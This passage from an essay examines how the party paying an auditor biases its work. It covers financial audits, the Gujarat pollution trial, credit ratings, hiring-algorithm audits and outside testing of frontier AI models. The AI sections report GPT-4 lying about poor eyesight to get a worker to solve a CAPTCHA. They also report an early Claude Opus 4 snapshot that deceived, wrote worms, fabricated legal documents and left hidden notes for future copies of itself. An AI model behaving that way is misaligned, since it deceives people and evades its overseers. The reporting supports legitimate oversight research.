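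The company being audited still pays the auditor. An audit committee is more independent than the managers whose accounts the auditor checks, but its members are directors of the same company and usually don't want a scandal. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of requiring companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that they knew of no reform in any country that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

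### The PCAOB in 2026

Inspection is the Act's most independent check on auditors, but its value depends on the inspector, the PCAOB. An attempt in Congress to abolish the PCAOB failed in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025). The SEC has since replaced most of the board's members and appointed a new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, a retired auditor from EY, one of the four largest audit firms (JD Supra, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*).

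The PCAOB's budget fell from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026, and its chair's pay fell by 52% (Ho, 2025, *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move Following SEC Pressure*). The board has approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

Logothetis wants inspectors to use the audit firms' own internal assessments to find risky clients. In Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026), he says this could lead to more inspections of individual audits. Relying on those assessments could also direct inspectors away from problems that a firm has missed or prefers not to record. The board has proposed dropping a 2024 requirement that the largest firms employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls,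 according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. The loss may be modest, because that expert would also have worked for the firm under review.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that inspectors may be under pressure to "turn a blind eye" to the largest firms. Outsiders would struggle to confirm this, because good inspection results can come from better audits or more lenient inspectors. Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026) reports that the PCAOB also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, although audits are supposed to serve investors.

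The people who hire auditors may not see inspectors' findings unless they ask. In CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair Jim Logothetis addresses the board's credibility problem*, a participant, Goldman, says he has to request inspection reports and wants firms to give them to audit committees every year. Logothetis liked the idea. Anyone designing inspections of AI assessors could include annual sharing of reports from the start with little effort.

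### Bias without bad intent

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, which they call "moral seduction". Disclosure rules and penalties for fraud are mostly based on the assumption that a biased assessor knows what they are doing. Three of the researchers tested a version of the moral seduction idea in experiments.

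The first experiment in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, used 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the rest read that they worked for an outside investor considering buying into the company. They then decided whether the company's accounting complied with the rules.

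Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The gap is modest, about 0.4 standard deviations, but it came from only a line of text about a hypothetical client, and nobody's fee depended on the answer. The auditors also had reasons to be strict, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

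The experiment has no neutral group, so the gap could mean that auditors are too lenient when a company hires them or too harsh when an investor does. When the auditors had to say what the right accounting would be, the two groups differed in the same direction, but Moore and colleagues report that the difference was not statistically significant.

For the other two experiments, a panel of eight professors set a benchmark value of $14 million for a company. In each experiment, 112 people, mostly young adults, worked in groups of four as a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side. They all read the same information about the company, and the buyer and seller negotiated a price. Each agent also gave a valuation that only the experimenter saw, and earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the benchmark.

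| Average private valuation | Buyer's agents | Seller's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment | $9.8 million | $17.6 million |
| Third experiment | $11.3 million | $16.5 million |

These gaps are large, at roughly one standard deviation or more. In the second experiment, agents were offered a fixed fee, a share of their side's success or the prospect of future business. The form of payment had no significant effect on the private valuations. In the third, every agent received the same fixed fee, but some never met their client and others spent a few minutes getting to know them. That made no significant difference either. With only about nine agents in each combination of role and condition, the experiments could easily have failed to detect a moderate effect of payment or personal contact.

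The agents knew that their role had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. In the second experiment, the buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000 on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. In the third, 57% of agents bet their valuations were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

This is fairly good evidence that bias does not require bad intent, since the agents lost money if their private estimates were wrong. But $3 is a weak incentive, and the agents had just seen their client's estimate, which may have anchored theirs. Their job was also to help one side, whereas an assessor's job is to be neutral. The experiments don't show how large the bias would be among people who test AI models, but they do suggest it would be worst where the criteria are vague, as they still are for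 AI audits. If so, an assessor's sincere belief that it is neutral should not reassure readers much.

### The Gujarat trial

The best test of changing who hires and pays the assessor comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat's factories with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. Each factory hires an audit firm, which visits three times a year and measures pollutants in the factory's air and water.

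Auditors in the scheme skipped measurements in at least some cases, despite safeguards that seemed strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and an audit firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report. Skipping measurements let auditors charge factories about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when doing one properly cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant.

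Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to run a two-year trial with 473 factories. They randomly put 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central pool of money that the researchers had raised paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
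- Engineers from independent colleges went back, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some factories that were still under the old system, without warning the auditors. They then had two readings of the same pollutant at the same place, one from the auditor and one from an engineer with no reason to please the factory.

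The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for fine particles in smoke, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, low enough for a factory to pass but not so low as to raise suspicion.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra share of readings that auditors reported as legal, compared with back-checks (all pollutants) | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
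| Particle readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit in back-checks | 19% | 14% |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the remaining cluster of readings below the limit shows that some continued.

Some firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of the 34 in the second year, and Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when it worked under the new system. The change in reporting therefore does not seem to be explained simply by the new system attracting more honest auditors, and these firms had evidently been capable of accurate work under the old system too.

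The factories also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups, whether or not they had submitted audits. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mostly because water pollution fell. The fall in air pollution was small and not statistically significant, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

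Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close a factory or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was slightly over. The average reduction also depends on a few factories with extremely high readings, and the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings. The effect on auditors' honesty is therefore much better established than the effect on pollution.

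### Why the trial cannot name the cause

Every factory under the new system got random assignment, central payment, back-checks and pay for accuracy together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues also expected the parts to depend on each other. An auditor who earns more but faces no checks can keep the extra money without doing better audits. Back-checks do little if factories still choose auditors who are known to be lenient. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of measurement will still skip the measurements.

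Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, suggest that checking the auditors' work helped in addition to changing who paid them. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when pay for accuracy began, and there was no such jump under the old system. Under the old system, auditors who had recently had a reading checked also became more accurate. A reform that copied only the central fund could therefore achieve less than the full set of changes did.

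The evidence on pay for accuracy seems to conflict with the experiments by Moore and colleagues, where such pay failed to remove the bias. The most likely explanation is that many Gujarat auditors were knowingly making up numbers. People can stop lying when it no longer pays, but they can't as easily correct a bias they don't notice. AI assessments could have either problem. A tester who knowingly misreports how many dangerous questions a model answered resembles a Gujarat auditor. One who sincerely finds a developer's safety argument convincing is closer to the agents in the experiments, and paying for accuracy would probably help less.

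It would also be hard to pay AI assessors for accuracy, which has to be confirmed by a back-check, where a second person repeats the measurement. A second team could rerun a test of a model if it had the same version and settings, but nobody has a correct answer against which to mark a judgement that a developer's safeguards are adequate. Random assignment would be difficult too, because it works best when assessors are interchangeable. Gujarat had dozens of qualified firms, while few teams can test a leading AI model well. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn the client's business, which seems to apply to AI.

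Although the Gujarat regulator had power over the factories, about 30% of them failed to submit a legally required audit in a typical year, and the researchers suspect that especially dirty ones avoided the audits. Where assessment is voluntary, a developer that dislikes its assigned assessor can refuse. The trial supports pooled funding for AI assessors only as part of a system that also covers assignment, checking and consequences.

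Cost was not a serious obstacle in Gujarat, where the researchers tentatively put it at around $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300. Two years may be too short to reveal every weakness, since auditors and back-checkers could later learn to collude.

### Credit ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They used to sell these ratings to investors, but in the early 1970s they began charging the issuers, the companies and governments that sell the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974. For about four years, the same corporate bond could have a Moody's rating that its issuer had paid for and an S&P rating that investors had paid for.

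Jiang, Stanford and Xie used this gap in a 2012 article in the *Journal of Financial Economics*. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings of the same bonds were lower on average. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and no longer differed from those of Moody's. S&P may have been too harsh before, so the higher ratings weren't necessarily wrong. But the rise was concentrated among bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit, where an agency would have the most reason to please the issuer and the issuer would have the most to gain.

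Duflo and colleagues summarise later studies with similar findings. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of CDOs, which are bundles of debt that banks sell to investors. The agency's surveillance team judged the CDOs more accurately than its ratings team, which was closer to the business side, and the difference between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades.

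These studies isolate the effect of payment better than the Gujarat trial does, although none of them assigned payment at random. They were possible because thousands of bonds have ratings from several agencies, and it is known which borrowers later defaulted. But there are few AI models for which two assessors paid by different parties have answered the same question, and even fewer for which later events have shown who was right.

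After highly rated CDOs failed on a large scale in the 2008 financial crisis, reformers tried to change how issuers chose and paid rating agencies. New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, had already reached an agreement with the agencies in 2008 that required issuers to pay upfront. Upfront payment weakens opinion shopping because an agency that collects its fee before giving a rating loses less by disappointing the client. In May 2010 the Senate voted for a stronger measure from Senator Al Franken. Issuers would still have paid for ratings, but a board under the SEC would have chosen the agency that gave each CDO or similar product its first rating.

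The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, required the SEC to study the idea and gave it wide discretion over what to do next. The SEC published its study in 2012 but never set up an assignment system, so the idea remains untested in ratings. Opponents reasonably worried that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, which is why the accuracy checks in Gujarat matter. Having investors pay again would not remove every conflict either, because investors who already own a bond don't want its rating to fall.

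### Reputation and liability

Defenders of client payment say that an auditor's main asset is its reputation. Clients pay for an auditor's signature because outsiders trust it, so an auditor who sells one false report risks losing the fees from all its other reports, and investors who lose money may sue. On this view, Andersen's collapse shows that the market punishes bad auditors severely.

The best evidence on whether fees for other services bias auditors comes from studies of "going-concern" opinions, which warn that a company may not survive another year. Clients dislike these warnings. In a 2002 study of financially distressed American companies in the *Journal of Accounting Research*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found that auditors who earned more from other services were no less likely to give the warning. They attributed this to auditors' fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation.

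That result counts against the claim that consulting fees buy a clean audit. But every auditor in the study was hired by the company it audited, so the study can't show how often auditors would have given warnings if someone else had hired them. The result is also compatible with the experiments by Moore and colleagues, in which working for one side made a difference but the form of payment did not seem to.

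An auditor's reputation affects its business even where lawsuits are rare. Skinner and Srinivasan (2012) studied ChuoAoyama, a large Japanese audit firm whose staff had helped a client commit fraud. Japanese investors seldom sued auditors, yet about a quarter of the firm's clients left before it was clear that the firm would close. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. This was evidently not enough to make auditors report honestly. A reputation for leniency was also valuable there, because factories chose their own auditors and the regulator had largely stopped reading the reports.

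Legal liability is a similarly limited deterrent. Moore and colleagues point out that an auditor knows the client personally and feels its displeasure immediately, while a lawsuit is distant and unlikely. If the bias is unconscious, the auditor will also see no reason to worry about being sued.

Both forms of discipline also depend on someone discovering a bad assessment and tracing it to the assessor. Andersen's name was on Enron's accounts, and the bankruptcy forced investigators to examine them. In AI, developers sometimes don't disclose who tested a model, and a flawed test may never lead to a visible accident. An assessor in that position has little public reputation to lose, but developers can still come to see it as difficult to work with.

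## The first commissioned assessments of AI, 2020 to 2024

When companies began to commission audits of AI systems around 2020, reputation was nearly the only check on an auditor's work. No American law required these audits, and no standard set out what they should contain. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), Rumman Chowdhury, who had founded an auditing company, estimated that there were 10 to 20 reputable firms.

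Two of the best-known early audits dealt with hiring software, for which American regulators have a fairly clear criterion, the four-fifths rule. A selection method is suspect if one group's pass rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. For example, if 60% of men and 45% of women pass a test, the ratio is 0.75, and regulators may investigate if the gap is also too large to be due to chance.

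### HireVue's audit and its press release

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants on recorded interviews and games. After critics accused its algorithms of bias, it hired ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. According to ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), the audit covered only a set of ready-made assessments for people starting their careers. ORCAA interviewed HireVue's staff, a customer and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. It then listed their concerns and agreed on remedies with HireVue. ORCAA did not examine the software's code or training data, though HireVue told The Markup that it had not limited ORCAA's access.

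ORCAA disclosed these limits. It had not examined HireVue's custom assessments, which predict how well someone would do in a particular job. It described the case it studied as "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall", because it had encouraged HireVue to pick a difficult one. It also relied on HireVue's own account of whether the remedies were in place.

In its press release, HireVue (2021) called the same case "representative". ORCAA had written that "the assessments", meaning the ones it examined, "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". HireVue quoted this but added its own name in brackets before "assessments", which made it sound like a finding about all its products. The next sentence of the release mentioned the single use case, so a careful reader could have worked out the scope. HireVue's chief data scientist later said that the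 case overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take.

HireVue could publicise its own summary of the report in its release, but readers of the full report could not easily correct that summary. One critic, whose article Low (2021) reposted, had to agree not to share the report in any way before downloading it, and therefore did not quote the relevant passages. O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit.

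ORCAA was not entirely detached either. It wrote that commissioning the audit and acting on it showed that HireVue "cares about issues of fairness and bias", a judgement about the client's motives that the audit had not tested. HireVue announced in the same release that the two companies would continue working together.

The audit led to some changes. HireVue's software had been sending very short answers to a human reviewer instead of scoring them, and minority candidates gave such answers more often. HireVue began scoring these answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in referrals to reviewers, but ORCAA did not report whether those candidates then did better. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) reported the audit together with HireVue's decision to stop analysing candidates' faces, but HireVue had started phasing out that analysis before the audit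 began. In January 2023 HireVue hired another firm, DCI Consulting, to carry out bias audits.

### Pymetrics and the right to publish

Pymetrics asked job applicants to play online games and used a model to compare their play with that of a client's successful employees. The company said that every model passed the four-fifths rule before release, and in 2020 it paid Northeastern University to check that claim. The terms are unusually well known because the lead auditor, Wilson, posted the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted final report in *Algorithm Audits*.

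Pymetrics paid Northeastern University $104,465 for the audit in three instalments. The last was due within 30 days of the project's end, while the auditors had 60 days to submit their report. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, which the auditors Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues wrote, confirms that all the money arrived before they delivered their findings, so Pymetrics could not withhold any over a bad result. The auditors had considered working unpaid, but feared this would set a precedent that would exclude auditors without other income and exploit graduate students.

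Pymetrics had 30 days to read any draft and ask the auditors to remove trade secrets. It could not otherwise edit the text or block it. If the findings were negative, it could start fixing the problem during that time and have the auditors describe the fix. If it gave the final report to its clients, it had to give them the whole report. These terms would have prevented most of the problems with HireVue's publicity.

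Wilson promised not to take a job with a competitor of Pymetrics. This clause helped keep the company's code secret, but it protected the company more than it protected the audit. A cooling-off period would have kept him from taking a job at Pymetrics itself.

The auditors received source code and material from seven completed client projects, including the data from one. They did not tell Pymetrics what tests they would run, although the company knew they might use fake data. They tried and failed to get a biased model past the company's checks by corrupting the training data, for example by imagining a client that supplied data from only one demographic group. But they found that a careless or malicious employee could release a model without testing it. Pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer to prevent this, which the auditors considered reasonable.

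The audit's main weakness was its scope. The auditors had agreed beforehand not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or test combined groups such as Black women. They also did not examine whether the games measured anything relevant to a job, or how Pymetrics checked models already in use. The audit therefore established that Pymetrics did what it said it did before releasing a model, but not that its software was fair. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examined early hiring audits and their incentives, and concluded that auditing would not produce accountability on its own.

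Four Pymetrics employees are also authors of the published paper, though not of the original report. The paper states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results. That may well be true, but co-writing a paper with the client is an obvious problem for independence in appearance.

### What happened to real applicants

Harver, another hiring-software company, bought Pymetrics in 2022. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 4.2 million applications that Pymetrics models had scored between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics supplied the data but had no right to edit, restrict or veto the research.

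With all the applications pooled, the models passed the four-fifths rule. They recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But under American guidelines, the rule applies to each position separately. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position, 10.6% of those with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the rate of the most successful group, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants.

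This does not show that the Northeastern auditors were wrong. They checked a test that Pymetrics ran before release, on a sample with equal numbers from each group. The people who apply for a particular job may differ from that sample. The newer data also include models from before the audit and probably some customised ones that it did not cover. But the audit left out models already in use, and the problem appeared in those models.

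### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first place to require such audits. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. Enforcement began in July 2023.

The city defines an independent auditor as one "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the audit's scope. The auditor must never have helped use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, it may not have an employment relationship with the employer or the vendor, or a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. These conditions address self-review and shareholdings, but leave the client with most of its influence over the auditor.

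| Point of influence | Position under Local Law 144 |
|---|---|
| Choice of assessor | The employer or the vendor chooses |
| Payment | The client may pay, with no explicit ban on contingent fees or limit on dependence on one client |
| Scope | The city sets the minimum calculations, by sex, race and combinations of the two |
| Access | The auditor works from data that the employer or vendor supplies |
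| Facts taken on trust | The city does not require the auditor to verify the data |
| Publication | The employer posts the summary |

Some auditors did more than the city required. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023) covered the Pymetrics product, and BABL AI stated that its fee did not depend on its decision. The audit was still close to an attestation, because the audited company had done the bias testing and BABL AI gave an opinion on whether the testing and results met the criteria.

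Stein and colleagues write that auditors chosen by the client are lenient because they want the client to choose them again. Local Law 144 is a poor test of that idea because it sets no passing score. In one of the city's own examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33, and the rule still allows the employer to use it. Employers therefore have little need for a lenient auditor. They have more reason to avoid an audit altogether, because a low published ratio could help a rejected applicant sue.

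Employers can often avoid the bias audit that New York City's Local Law 144 requires for hiring tools. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. In practice, the employer decides whether its tool meets this test. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices from 13. Outsiders cannot tell whether the other employers broke the law or had no tool that it covered. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later found 44 reports covering 116 audits, and reports for only about 2% of the Fortune 500.

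Nearly all the audits in *Null Compliance* reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have stopped using theirs or decided that the law did not apply to them. The ratios may also be high because the city lets a vendor combine data from many employers. This can hide bias in individual positions, a problem that Bommasani and colleagues point out the city's guidance does not address.

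Enforcement was weak as well. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review of enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 by the state comptroller, New York's chief auditor. The city department responsible relied on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. The department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Employers had little reason to expect a fine, although one that used an unaudited tool for 30 days could in theory owe up to $44,000.

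The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, and the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. The city's experience provides little evidence about whether paid auditors are honest, because so few employers published anything. It does show that a mandate needs a regulator who knows which companies it covers. Later state laws for frontier AI developers should have less trouble identifying those companies, because there are so few of them.

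### GPT-4 and the first frontier tests

Hiring audits had the four-fifths rule, but nobody had agreed on what to test for in a general-purpose model when OpenAI was preparing GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. OpenAI asked more than 50 outside experts to red-team the model, including ARC Evals, a team led by Beth Barnes at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024) mentions that Barnes had previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Such backgrounds were not unusual in a field this small.

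ARC Evals tested whether GPT-4 could, without human help, gather resources, copy itself to other computers and avoid being shut down. It found that the versions it tested were ineffective at these tasks. In one exercise, the model claimed to have poor eyesight to persuade a freelance worker to solve an online puzzle meant to keep out bots.

The testers had early versions of the model and could not fine-tune it, meaning train it further for particular tasks. They never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI disclosed these limits in its system card, the safety document published with the model. It added that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge such risks in that version.

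OpenAI called the work red-teaming and acknowledged its limits, but some outsiders took it for an audit. In 2024 ARC Evals, by then an independent organisation called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), tried to correct this. It said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight, and that nobody should think it had audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's model Claude. It described both jobs as informal pilots or research collaborations. METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the labs what it found, and there was no formal expectation that its results would affect the decision to release a model.

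Other red-teamers worked under similar restrictions. When OpenAI set up a standing network of red-teamers in September 2023, it said they would work under non-disclosure agreements, though it had often published red-teaming findings itself. Readers therefore saw what OpenAI chose to publish. A tester who disagreed with the published account would have had difficulty saying so, though this does not mean that OpenAI hid anything important.

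An Anthropic employee cited METR's frank statement of its limits in an online discussion as evidence that no outside body could yet carry out a serious audit. METR replied that the labs' willingness to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than its own capacity, and that labs including Anthropic could do substantially more. Both were probably partly right, since METR admitted that it could not promise thorough tests for every leading lab at short notice. METR has since carried out fuller reviews.

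### What researchers proposed

Researchers had identified many of these problems by 2022. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 people involved in algorithm auditing or related work. They recommended compulsory independent audits against defined standards, disclosure of the main findings, and formal evaluation and possibly accreditation of auditors. In *Outsider Oversight*, published the same year, Raji and three colleagues compared audits in finance, health and environmental regulation. They concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make companies accountable, and that much depended on the institutions around the audits.

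Part of the problem was legal. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) quotes an auditor from the 2022 survey who considered the law the biggest barrier. The American statute against computer hacking seemed to make it a crime to break a website's terms of service, which auditors often do when they collect data automatically. In 2020 a federal court declined to apply the statute to such research, but auditors kept worrying. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, under which AI developers would promise not to sue good-faith safety researchers or suspend their accounts.

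These protections matter most to people who test a system without the company's permission, and do less for an assessor who has signed a contract in return for access. Chowdhury told The Markup that she had turned down audits when companies demanded to review them before public release. Refusing protected her independence, but the companies could still look for a less demanding auditor.

Accreditation could exclude incompetent auditors, but it would not remove the client's influence. KPMG was full of licensed professionals and still produced its tax shelters. It was also unclear what an accredited auditor would certify. In Axios' *Everybody wants to audit AI, but nobody knows how*, published in early 2024, KPMG's chief operating officer said the firm was developing AI auditing services. EY's technology chief said he did not know how an audit that served as a "certifying mark" would technically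 work. Senator John Hickenlooper warned that without clear standards companies would hire the cheapest auditor. In 2025, Farley and Lansang were still calling for compulsory audits under government oversight.

### Why developers wanted control

Developers had several reasons to limit outsiders' access, some better than others. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, take seriously developers' concerns about privacy and security, which conflict with evaluators' need for access. They add that evaluators also have information to protect. A developer that sees an evaluator's test questions could train its model on them, which would make the results worthless.

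Protecting secrets can justify close control over auditors' access, but not over their conclusions. Under the Pymetrics contract, the auditors did all their analysis on a virtual computer that the company had set up, so code and data could not easily leak, but they kept the final say over what they wrote.

Fear of liability is an understandable reason to decline an audit, but a worse one for the public. O'Neil said that companies' lawyers most often turned her away because an audit might find a problem the company could not fix, and the company could then no longer plausibly deny knowing about it. Confidentiality eases that fear and makes companies more willing to commission audits, but it also hides problems from the people they affect. Compulsory audits would prevent companies from choosing not to look for problems.

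Giving assessors access also takes time and engineering work. Anthropic said that its collaboration with METR had required significant support from its own staff. A commenter on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a LessWrong post, explained that Anthropic had been rebuilding its systems at the time, which made it hard to keep the model running for outsiders, and that both organisations kept changing their contact people. Another proposal in the comments was that once ten people at a lab can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to use it too. By then the lab has already made the model work for its own staff, so adding one outsider should take less work. The rule would give assessors earlier access, but they would still need a separate right to publish their findings.

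## Pre-release tests and outside reviews, January 2025 to August 2026

By 2025 the leading developers regularly invited outsiders to test new models before release. The results usually reached the public through the developers' own system cards. The developer chooses what to quote from an assessor, can add a reply, and decides when the card appears. Fortune (2025) reported in May that Google and OpenAI had drawn criticism because cards for their latest models were late or missing. Without a card, readers also miss any outside results it would have included.

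### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to its *System Card* (2025), Anthropic had contracted with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, to reduce the risk of blind spots in Anthropic's own assessment. Apollo received an early snapshot, a copy of the model from before training was finished. In most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost" and then observed what the model did when deception would help.

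The snapshot deceived more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. It tried to write self-spreading computer worms, made up legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice and the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But the snapshot deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic against deploying it "either internally or externally".

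Anthropic published this advice in the card, which is evidence against the simplest concern about paid assessments, that the client will hide unfavorable findings. News reports such as Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) brought the advice to a wider audience and made clear that it concerned an early version.

Anthropic released a later version of the model. It wrote that Apollo's findings largely matched what its own staff saw in the snapshot. It attributed most of the behaviour to the snapshot's readiness to obey harmful instructions, which it had not yet fixed when Apollo ran the tests. It also pointed out that the tests were artificial, with company names like "SocialMedia Co.", and that none of them used a typical prompt asking for a helpful and harmless assistant. Still, it called the increase in deception over its previous model "highly concerning".

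Anthropic had no results for the final model from Apollo, the outside assessor that had found the problem, so only Anthropic had checked the fix. It believed that the model now behaved roughly like others on the market, based largely on similar scenarios that it had run with its own automated tool.

The obvious remedy was for Apollo to repeat its tests on the final version. Anthropic could not have repeated them exactly itself, because Apollo had not shared their full details, as Anthropic (2025) explained in a later risk report. Keeping the tests secret stops a developer from training on them, but it also means that only the tester can confirm a fix, so a contract for such tests should probably include a second round.

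Apollo had also advised against internal use. In the card, Anthropic replied to Apollo about the released model but did not say whether its own staff had been using the snapshot. Apollo published its own report after the card came out, so readers did not have to rely on Anthropic's account alone.

The US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute also tested Claude Opus 4 before release. Both are government bodies and had weaker commercial reasons to please Anthropic. Anthropic wrote less about their tests in the card, where the section on them lists subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks but gives no results.

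### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it reported a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Earlier models had scored below 2%, according to Fortune (2025). Until the o3 announcement, Epoch had not disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the problems.

A contractor for Epoch AI complained on the forum LessWrong that mathematicians who had contributed problems to the FrontierMath benchmark did not know about OpenAI's role. Epoch then gave the details in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a set that Epoch held out. Epoch was free to test any model on the problems and publish the results.

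Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised in a reply to the original post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Besiroglu wrote that the contract had limited what Epoch could say, but that Epoch should have insisted on being open with its contributors. Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train models on the problems.

OpenAI measured o3's published score itself, on problems it owned and had the answers to. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported the result accurately. But he told readers that Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the hold-out set, which was still in development, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI did not pay for a favourable score, and nothing in the affair shows that it trained o3 on the problems.

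A hold-out set is a good check, but a small one can only catch large score inflation. Suppose it has 50 problems, and a model can really solve 25% of problems of this kind. By chance alone, its score on the set could easily be anything from about 13% to 37%. The set would therefore reveal the inflation if the model had scored 60% on problems with known answers, but not if it had scored 32%.

The late disclosure was the easier fault to avoid. If people know who paid for a test, readers can discount the result and contributors can refuse to take part. Epoch AI now lists its funders and the amounts they gave in *Our Funding*, including $70,000 from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving in March 2025 for improvements to FrontierMath.

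### METR's second opinions

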